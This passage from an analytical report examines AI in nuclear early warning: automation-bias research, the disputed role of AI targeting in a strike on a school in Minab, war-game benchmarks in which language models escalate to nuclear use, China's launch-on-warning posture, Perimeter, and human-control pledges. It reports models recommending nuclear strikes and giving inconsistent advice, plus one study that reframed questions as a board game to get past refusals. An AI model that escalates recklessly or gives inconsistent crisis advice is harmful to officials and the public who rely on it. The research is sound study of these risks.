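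Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined how experience with AI changes this reliance in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human. People with almost no experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust leveled off among people with the most knowledge. Horowitz compares this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence.

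If warning officers respond the same way, a short introduction to AI could make wary officers overconfident. The participants were members of the public, though, and a trained officer may know a lot about missile tracks but little about machine learning. The experiment doesn't show which kind of knowledge would matter more.

Tests that combine nuclear decisions, AI and military participants have barely begun. Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* describes a workshop at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, where military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Such a workshop can suggest where people might make mistakes, but showing that AI caused them would require a comparison with people who had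 no AI. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made that comparison with serving warning officers.

### The strike on a school in Minab

A case from conventional war shows how hard it can be to establish whether a human check failed. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

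AI's part in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had played any role in the strike, but said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

The pace alone does not show that people lacked time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if 100 teams worked in parallel, each team would have had more than two hours per target. Extra time does not fix outdated intelligence, though. An officer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated file the software used will confirm the mistake. The officer would need newer evidence, such as a recent photograph of the building. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, somebody had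 better information but no effective way to stop the strike.

Stale files are less of a danger in nuclear warning, because the sensors show what is happening now. But the attackers in Iran could have waited until the next day to strike a doubtful target, while a president who fears losing silo missiles can't postpone the decision whether to launch them.

### Language models in nuclear war games

Officials may also ask a language model to summarize a crisis or draft options, so it matters what these models tend to recommend. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran war games between invented countries and found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China war game. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', but the game had no nuclear options.

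*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described without numbers.

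Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows on how many it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21 games, but a nuclear weapon may not have exploded in all 20. Payne scores each action and counts any score above 450 as crossing the threshold. Threatening a strategic strike scores 850, so a model that made this threat without first using a nuclear weapon would still count as having crossed the threshold. In one game, Claude described such a threat in its written reasoning as "staying below actual nuclear use".

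Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began by accident. Payne's rules occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model was told. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the rules changed each to all-out war. Gemini's all-out war was deliberate and came by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

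GPT-5.2 escalated much more often in games with a deadline, crossing the tactical threshold on all eight sides it played, compared with one of six in games without one. The deadlines fixed the turn on which the game ended and a losing side lost for good. They did not limit how long the model could think, so the result is not evidence that a shortage of thinking time makes it reckless. A player facing final defeat has nothing to lose by a desperate last move, whereas a real leader has to live with the consequences. Payne also notes that the deadline games used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

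No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent stepped back only 25 percent of the time. However, Payne's instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and told some players that the opportunity might not come again. The models' written reasoning repeated these lines as grounds for escalating. The games therefore show how the models played their assigned characters, which may differ from how they would advise an official who asked a neutral question.

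*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The models chose from a fixed list of actions and answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers and making a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent.

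GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference in results can't be due only to the choice of models. Part of the difference arises because each additional turn gives a player another chance to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in 28 percent of games that long. The rest probably comes from the instructions, the victory conditions, and crises that grew worse as each side responded to the other.

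Inconsistency may be a more serious fault in an adviser than aggression. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. An official who asked only once would get one confident answer and not see the disagreement. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and without answers from human experts nobody can say which rate is too high.

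*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much the wording and even the language of the instructions can matter. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons on the last move against a country without any. A launch guaranteed victory, retaliation was impossible, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched at least 83 percent of the time in every version. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was level or ahead, but launched 90 percent of the time when it was losing.

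When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93 percent of the time in English and 17 percent in Japanese. In another test, where its side was already winning, telling it in English to reason in Japanese cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. Touchent presented the choice as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The high rates therefore don't reliably predict what those models would tell an official who asked directly.

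Touchent asked the model to choose, but the same model can look cautious when asked to forecast other people's choices. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models to assess the war in Iran as it unfolded. They rated a nuclear detonation highly unlikely and nuclear threats more plausible, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that using a nuclear weapon would guarantee the destruction of whoever used it.

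The newest models in these nuclear tests date from early 2026, and no published test appears to cover the more capable ones on sale by the end of that year. None of the tests measures how a model would respond to a missile warning, because the models were given descriptions of a crisis and did not have to judge whether sensor data were right. A more useful test would give a model the conflicting reports from past false alarms, such as the one in November 1979, when NORAD's displays showed an attack but satellites detected no launches. It would also include simulated attacks and measure how often the model correctly identified the false alarms and the attacks.

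### Would nuclear officers distrust the machine?

Many people who know the military expect warning officers to distrust machines rather than show automation bias. An officer who understands that a mistake could kill millions has strong reason to doubt a computer. Horowitz thinks militaries have strong incentives to train warning officers against automation bias. There can also be a "trust gap" with new technology, in which people rely on it less than its performance deserves. In one survey, soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

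An officer who firmly opposes letting AI launch missiles can still trust its warnings of an attack. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested in 2021 that the United States should promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would want AI to make those decisions. But McGuire also says that AI should be used throughout nuclear command and will greatly benefit early warning.

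In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could reject what their screens showed because data straight from the sensors contradicted it. These episodes seem to support the optimists, but they are much weaker evidence of what officers would do if all their information came through the software.

Distrusting software is not always safe either. If good software correctly labels an alarm as false, an officer who ignores it may keep treating the alarm as a possible attack and use up the president's time. Horowitz makes this point about trust gaps, but adds that a little distrust of an effective algorithm could be a useful hedge when it reports an attack. The safest officer would therefore need more evidence to accept an alarm as real than to dismiss it as false, but would still recognize a real attack.

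An experiment with serving warning officers could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would show all of them the same simulated sensor data under a realistic time limit, and give half of them an AI assessment as well. The data would include both attacks and false alarms, and the AI would be confidently wrong about some of the false alarms. If officers with the AI accepted more of those false alarms as real than officers without it, automation bias would be a danger in nuclear warning. If they accepted no more, and still recognized the attacks, the optimists would have strong evidence. Repeating the test with a conventional target would show whether higher stakes make officers more skeptical.

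The experiment would need about 290 judgments in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of false alarms that officers accept. A few dozen officers could provide them if each judged several alarms, but the total would have to be somewhat higher because answers from the same officer tend to be alike. Militaries could also check their own records to see how often officers were right when they overruled the software. They could publish both results without revealing what their sensors can detect.

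## How to tell whether a state will launch on warning or automate retaliation

Officers can act on their doubts about an alarm only if the government's launch posture gives them time. A government that fears for its nuclear force can respond in at least five ways, and outsiders can often see which it has chosen years before any alarm.

| Response | Signs | Effect on the risk of a mistaken launch |
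|---|---|---|
| Harden or hide the force | Quieter submarines, more patrols, launchers that leave their garrisons, decoys | Lowers it, because the government can afford to wait |
| Build more weapons | New silos, faster warhead production | Lowers it if the weapons can hide, does much less if they sit in silos |
| Launch on warning | Warning satellites and radars, armed missiles on alert, drills that start with a warning | Raises it |
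| Delegate authority | Commanders who hold launch codes, drills in which they launch after losing contact with the capital | Mixed: leaders have less reason to hurry, but more people can launch by mistake |
| Automate retaliation | Explosion or warning sensors linked to launch equipment, official hints that such a system exists | Depends mostly on what sets the system off |

Hiding the force is the safest response because it raises the launch threshold. An attacker needs another warhead or two to destroy each new silo, but each silo also gives the owner another missile to lose by waiting.

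Most of these signs have more than one explanation. On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues describe the launch as the first test of that missile's full range. It suggests that China is working on its sea-based force, but it doesn't show whether the submarines are quiet enough to survive.

Warning satellites are also ambiguous evidence, because a state might want them even if it never planned to launch on warning. A few minutes' warning lets mobile launchers leave their garrisons and missile defenses get ready. A silo crew can use those minutes only to launch, so the strongest sign of a launch-on-warning posture is a field of silo missiles that are kept on alert, fitted with warheads and connected to the warning network.

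### China's early warning counterstrike

China is the main current case, and its term for a launch-on-warning posture is "early warning counterstrike." *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders 2025), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, finds that China has all three things a basic version requires: sensors that can detect and track an attack, missiles that can launch at short notice, and a command system that can reach a decision and send orders in time. It adds that China does not yet appear to have adopted the posture.

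The sensors are the easiest part to confirm. According to *Launch on warning*, an account of the study on the Polish defense website Defence24, Pentagon reports credited China with at least one warning satellite in 2019 and at least three by 2022. China launched two more in 2024 and early 2025. Logan and Saunders also count at least seven large warning radars at six sites, with a range of about 4,000 kilometers according to Chinese reports. With only three satellites, according to Defence24, the loss of one could blind the system. Five would make it less fragile, though still easy to damage.

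Waiting for radar confirmation leaves little time to decide. A warhead traveling at 7 kilometers per second covers the radar's 4,000-kilometer range in under ten minutes. If Chinese crews needed five minutes to carry out an order, a leader who waited for a radar beside the silos to confirm the attack would have about four and a half minutes to decide. If they needed the nine minutes that Fetter and colleagues allow for saving all the American silo missiles, the leader would have less than one. A radar closer to the attacker would add a few minutes. The short decision time may be one reason China would hesitate to adopt a strict two-sensor rule.

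The Pentagon's December 2025 report says that China has probably loaded DF-31-class missiles into more than 100 silos and very likely intends these missiles for early warning counterstrike (quoted in Erickson 2025, *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up*). These intercontinental missiles use solid fuel, so crews don't have to fuel them before launch. The previous year's report said only that China had loaded "at least some" missiles into its new silos, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

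The Pentagon also revealed that in December 2024 China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training center. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* mentions a similar test in September 2023. A country that plans to launch on warning has to practice this because it must empty many silos within minutes, but a country planning to strike first, or to fire whatever survived an attack, might practice it too. Knowing what triggered an exercise would help distinguish these plans. Defence24 describes one reported drill in which a brigade received a warning of incoming missiles, fired its own, and dispersed its equipment a minute before the enemy warheads were due.

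It is less clear whether the missiles in the silos carry warheads. SIPRI estimates that China has about 34 deployed warheads and keeps the rest of its roughly 620 in storage, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). If that is right, most of the 100 or more loaded silos hold missiles that could not deliver a nuclear counterstrike within minutes. One submarine carries 12 missiles, so if SIPRI's count includes an armed submarine on patrol, only about 22 warheads would remain for everything on land. SIPRI may be undercounting, because satellites can't show whether a missile inside a closed silo has a warhead. But the gap between the number of loaded silos and SIPRI's count of deployed warheads helps explain how China could have all the parts of the posture without yet having adopted it. A rise in SIPRI's figure from 34 toward 100 would be stronger evidence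 of a change than more silos.

### Who could stop a Chinese launch

Cunningham (2024) explains that only China's top civilian and military leaders may authorize nuclear use, so China has traditionally given preventing unauthorized launches ("negative control") priority over ensuring that ordered launches happen ("positive control"). Launch on warning makes that priority harder to maintain because it leaves little time to authorize a launch. Defence24 reports that an order is supposed to come from both the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. Gathering both in less than half an hour would be practically impossible.

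China seems unlikely to let commanders decide whether to launch. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper for the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Cheng (2025) argues that Xi Jinping would be reluctant to delegate launch authority in advance because he has centralized power and doubts the military's reliability. Xi has had reason to doubt the military. By Erickson's count, purges of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, removed at least eight generals between July 2023 and August 2024.

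Another solution would be to approve a response in advance and begin it automatically when a warning meets set conditions, leaving Xi the power to cancel it. Defence24 considers the greatest danger to be that a planned response begins after an accident or a limited attack and nobody manages to stop it.

A false alarm is much more likely to cause a launch if Xi has to cancel the launch than if he has to order it. Suppose a false alarm gets past the officers, aides have a 70 percent chance of reaching Xi in time, and Xi, if reached, would recognize the mistake nine times in ten. If the missiles need his order, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent. If they launch unless he stops them, it is 37 percent, because the 30 percent of cases in which aides can't reach him also end in a launch. A frightened planner might still prefer missiles that launch unless Xi stops them, because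 in a real attack, missiles that need his order would stay in their silos at least 30 percent of the time.

Logan and Saunders acknowledge that open sources don't reveal the exact launch rules China would follow. Cheng notes that China could copy the American model, in which one person decides whether to launch, two sensors confirm the attack, and the decision-maker can wait until after the warheads land. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system.

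### Does vulnerability explain China's choice?

If vulnerability drives states to launch on warning, China should have become interested in doing so while its force was vulnerable and should lose interest as the force becomes safer. The evidence fits the first prediction fairly well. China began building its large warning radars in 2009. In 2010 the Second Artillery, as the Rocket Force was then called, ordered more research on early warning counterstrike, and by the next year its academy had a research group on the subject. At the time, a single strike might have destroyed most of China's small arsenal. China decided how far to expand that arsenal later, in the military reforms of 2015–16, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026).

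But China's force had been vulnerable for decades before 2010. Zhang's account suggests why that had mattered less. China built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union and stopped adding to it once it could hit Soviet cities. It had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, but the United States was then close to an ally. In the years after 2011, Chinese leaders began to treat the United States as their chief opponent, which made the same weakness look much more serious. The research order came slightly before 2011, so the change of adversary can't be the whole explanation. Still, the change suggests that a government's fear depends on who could attack it as well as on how many of its missiles would survive.

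So far, China's behavior doesn't fit the second prediction well. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now. Defence24 argues that the larger arsenal would survive an attack better than ever, which removes most of the original reason for launching on warning. Yet China has kept adding satellites and filling silos.

One possible reason is that the growth went mostly into silos, and the CSIS estimates suggest that an American strike would still destroy nearly all of them. The total number of warheads rose much faster than the number that could survive such a strike. But China could have put more of its new missiles on trucks or submarines, so early warning became useful partly because China chose silos.

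Chinese planners may also be preparing for threats that don't exist yet. In November 2026 the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found growing worry that AI would help American weapons find and destroy China's missiles, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could let the United States shorten its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. There is no public sign that the United States plans to do this, but Chinese officers have a reason to speed up China's own process if they believe it does.

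Vulnerability may also matter less than politics or prestige. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy whom Cheng cites, thinks the secrecy and loyalty of Xi's circle have reduced debate about nuclear weapons and made it easier to expand the arsenal rapidly. The United States has kept the option of launching on warning long after its secure submarines made it unnecessary.

The next decade should help distinguish between these explanations. The Pentagon predicted in 2024 that China's next class of missile submarine would arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to Erickson. If the new submarines are hard to find and China then takes silo missiles off alert, it probably kept them on alert mainly because it feared losing its nuclear force in a first strike. That fear was probably not the main reason if alert levels keep rising even after China has submarines that are hard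 to find.

### Can a state keep its no-first-use pledge and launch on warning?

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the promise in a November 2025 white paper. Some American officials doubt the promise. In 2021 the head of US Strategic Command said the policy had large loopholes.

Cheng finds that China still keeps its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, both in its doctrine and in how its forces operate. Cheng looked for five signs of a change and found two, more warheads mounted on missiles and drills at higher alert, but both could reflect a wish to retaliate faster. The other three signs were absent, since China had not dropped the pledge from official statements or begun to rehearse first use, and Chinese writers who want to abandon the pledge remain a minority. Missile exercises start from the assumption that an enemy has already used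 nuclear weapons, and some simulate radioactive contamination. Cheng adds that China's leaders might still break the pledge if they faced a threat to their survival.

Even in China, people disagree about whether launching on warning would break the country's no-first-use pledge. The *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 military textbook, allows a rapid counterstrike once China is certain that an enemy has launched nuclear missiles, even if none has landed. Asia Times reports that Logan and Saunders agree that such a posture would not formally abandon the pledge. But in 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that launching on warning violates no first use and called on all nuclear states to abandon the practice.

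Fu's view is more convincing in practice because the textbook requires a certainty that sensors can't provide. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) asks what China should do if it can't tell whether incoming missiles are nuclear, or whether they are aimed at its nuclear weapons or at other targets nearby. If China launched and the warheads turned out to be conventional, or the alarm false, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating. An analyst can therefore believe that China's pledge is sincere and still worry about a mistaken launch.

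### American and Russian policy in late 2026

The United States keeps the ability to launch on warning but does not require a president to use it. In 2022 the Biden administration confirmed that US forces can withstand an initial attack and that presidents need not rely on launch under attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*.

The Trump administration has not published a formal review to replace that one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that the 2018 review from President Trump's first term was sufficient. By August, Colby was leading a less formal "nuclear strategy review" and wanted to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons before it can use them, according to Arms Control Association's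 *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). This could reduce the pressure on both sides, because the United States would have less need to hit enemy silos before the missiles in them launched, and China would have less reason to fear a disarming strike.

Colby calls secure second-strike forces essential and worries more about a regional war than a surprise attack. In a regional war, one side might mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack and have very little time to decide how to respond, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026).

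Supporters of the American posture argue mainly that an attacker can't count on destroying the silo missiles before they launch, and that if the missiles were not already on alert, putting them on alert during a crisis might look like preparation for an attack. Critics answer that the option to launch on warning, combined with the president's sole authority, leaves one person with a few minutes to decide.

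Russia's 2024 doctrine permits but does not require a launch before impact. Podvig thinks Russia would wait for explosions on its territory, while other analysts assume it can launch on warning. The Russian government has not publicly settled the question.

Nobody can establish what either country's leader would do. Written policy, equipment and officers' habits indicate what is possible, but the only evidence about a president's choice comes from volunteers, such as those in the Nuclear Biscuit experiment, most of whom launched. A cautious planner facing either country will assume that it would launch on warning.

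### How Perimeter works

A state may fear losing its leaders more than losing its missiles. In a study of how much time a president would have, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, called an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make sure that such an attack would not prevent retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe these steps:

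1. Somebody turns the system on. It does nothing until then.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and gives launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

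Perimeter therefore combines automation with delegation, because it automatically transfers launch authority to a person who then decides whether to launch. Unlike launch on warning, it activates only after an explosion. False alarms like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could not trigger it, because there would be no explosion for its sensors to detect. It might make a mistaken launch less likely, since a leader who trusts it can wait out an uncertain alarm, confident that somebody will retaliate if the capital is destroyed.

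Its main weakness is that one event could satisfy several conditions. Suppose the sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion in one crisis out of 1,000, and the link to the leadership fails in one out of 100. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one crisis out of 100,000. If whatever causes the false report also cuts the link half the time, both happen in one out of 2,000. The sensors could also correctly detect an explosion without identifying its cause. A terrorist bomb or a weapons accident in Moscow could destroy the leadership and leave an officer in a bunker to guess which country was responsible.

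Little reliable information exists about Perimeter today. *Debunking Trump's Claim He Rebuilt US Nuclear Arsenal*, a Substack post by dpyne, recounts that when President Trump warned former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev to watch his words, Medvedev reminded him how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" can be. This suggests that Russian politicians find it useful to mention Perimeter, whatever condition it is in.

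### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to a first strike. An attacker might destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation, but would gain nothing by doing so if a machine guaranteed the response.

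Automating retaliation would be a flawed response to the real danger to the command system, and the flaw depends on the trigger. A machine that acted on sensor warnings would be fast enough, but it would also act on the false alarms that officers now catch. If it waited for explosions, like Perimeter, it would avoid most of those alarms, but it would not need to be fast, because surviving submarines could retaliate hours later. The United States would then need a surviving person with authority and a working way to send an order. Airborne command posts and relay aircraft already serve that purpose.

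Other replies are that nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train the machine on, and that programmers can build their own fears into it. The Soviet program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions. Its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

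Speed makes errors harder to stop. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Although the market recovered, a bombed city would not. An enemy might also hack an automated nuclear system to trigger or disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could hack an opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with that ability went on to launch a nuclear attack.

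In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

### Would automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

The case for a Dead Hand assumes a state that fears attack, but Schwartz and Horowitz examine a state that wants to take something. Such a state would struggle to threaten a nuclear-armed opponent credibly, because both sides know that carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An automated launch system might make a nuclear threat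 credible in the same way, because a computer would launch even if doing so were irrational.

Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use, then a version in which Putin promised to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In the human-controlled version, Putin had given the order to the military. In the automated version, an AI system would launch if Russia's warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

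The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and was a harder test because the automated threat no longer included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the second study's wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both threats in random order.

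Explicit threats worked better than the vague one in every study. In the first, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The additional effect of automation was much less consistent:

| Effect of automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
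|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems likelier if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference (39% and 39%) |
| More willing to back down | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accidental launch seems likelier | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28% and 26%) |

In theory, automation makes people believe the threat, and that belief makes them back down. Only the first study, which used the strongest wording, found both effects. In the second, people believed the automated threat more but did not clearly back down more. The MPs backed down more, but not because they believed the threat more. Even in the first study, belief explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down.

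Schwartz and Horowitz suggest MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, and wanted to avoid even a small chance of disaster. Or MPs may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for yielding to a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The difference is about ten MPs, and each MP read both threats, so the contrast was hard to miss. The results are reasonable evidence that automation could help a coercer, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

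The scenario also gave the coercer a large advantage, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that the system was on and that it had kept no secret way to turn it off. Without that proof, the opponent would have good reason to think the government could still back down.

### Fear and coercion leave different signs

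A state's vulnerability is a less reliable guide to whether it will automate retaliation if the state wants to coerce others. A state that fears attack has less reason to automate as its second-strike forces become safer. A state that wants to coerce may still want automation, even with better submarines, because its deliberate threats are hard to believe when both sides can retaliate. An automated threat doesn't depend on anyone choosing to carry it out.

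A state that automates retaliation out of fear should build a different system from one that does so to coerce an opponent. The frightened state needs a trigger that works after its leaders are dead, such as nuclear explosions on its own soil together with a lost link to the capital. It also has reason to leave the final launch decision to a person, as the Soviet Union did, because it gains nothing from an accident. The coercer needs a trigger that its opponent might set off, such as aircraft crossing a given line in a conventional war. It also has to advertise the system, and it gains if people doubt that anyone could stop it.

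The coercer's system is far more dangerous in a false alarm. In Putin's imagined threat, a radar that mistook a flock of birds or a civilian airliner for a NATO strike aircraft could start a nuclear war, even if both countries had perfectly secure forces and neither had attacked. Some of that danger is deliberate, since an opponent who fears an accident has another reason to give way. Threats can also backfire. In the first British study, explicit nuclear threats raised support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. But a leader who wants Estonia this month may not care, because new weapons take years to arrive.

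## How to choose safeguards and check that they work

A safeguard makes a mistaken launch less likely only if it changes something on the path from sensor to order. There are five things it could change:

| What changes | Examples | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The need to launch quickly | Quieter submarines, dispersed launchers, an end to launch on warning | The leader can wait for an explosion and still retaliate |
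| The time available | Radars that face south, satellites that track glide vehicles | More minutes between confirmation and the last useful order |
| The reliability of the alarm | Independent sensors, launch notices, tests of warning software | Fewer false alarms that two sensors seem to confirm |
| The ambiguity of the weapon | Separate bases for nuclear and conventional missiles, limits on glide vehicles | Officers can rule out a nuclear strike before impact |
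| Who decides | Pledges of human control, bans on automatic launch | Somebody with independent evidence can say no |

A safeguard must match the failure it is meant to prevent. A radar crew that hasn't been told about a research rocket may mistake it for an attack, even if their country has pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Advance notice of the launch can help prevent that mistake, but it doesn't help a president whose missile silos are about to be hit.

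Since 2022, most diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has focused on who decides whether to launch. A promise to leave that decision to humans is probably the easiest one to make, because no government has said it wants a machine to decide.

### What governments have promised

The earliest of the recent pledges is still one of the broadest. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing", which later pledges often leave out, extends the promise to the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader.

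| Date | Who | What humans must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, the UK and the US | Actions that inform or carry out a decision on nuclear use | None |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | None |
| December 2024 | US Congress | Carrying out the president's decisions | A statement of policy in a statute |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | None |
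| May 2026 | The US, in a report to the NPT conference | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions | None; a president can change it |
| May 2026 | Russia, in a report to the same conference | Human judgment must play "a decisive role" | None |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, according to a US official | "Major military actions" | None, and no written text |

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association, collects most of this wording. It also describes a declaration on military AI, drafted by the State Department in 2023, that would have extended the 2022 wording to every government that joined. The published version has no such language.

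The American statute is the only item in the table that is law, but it states a policy rather than banning any particular system. It also concerns what happens after the president has decided, so it would not stop software from supplying a false warning beforehand.

In 2025, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against a UN resolution that asked for much the same promise they had made in 2022. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly then adopted it on December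 1 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the three countries among the nine opponents, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

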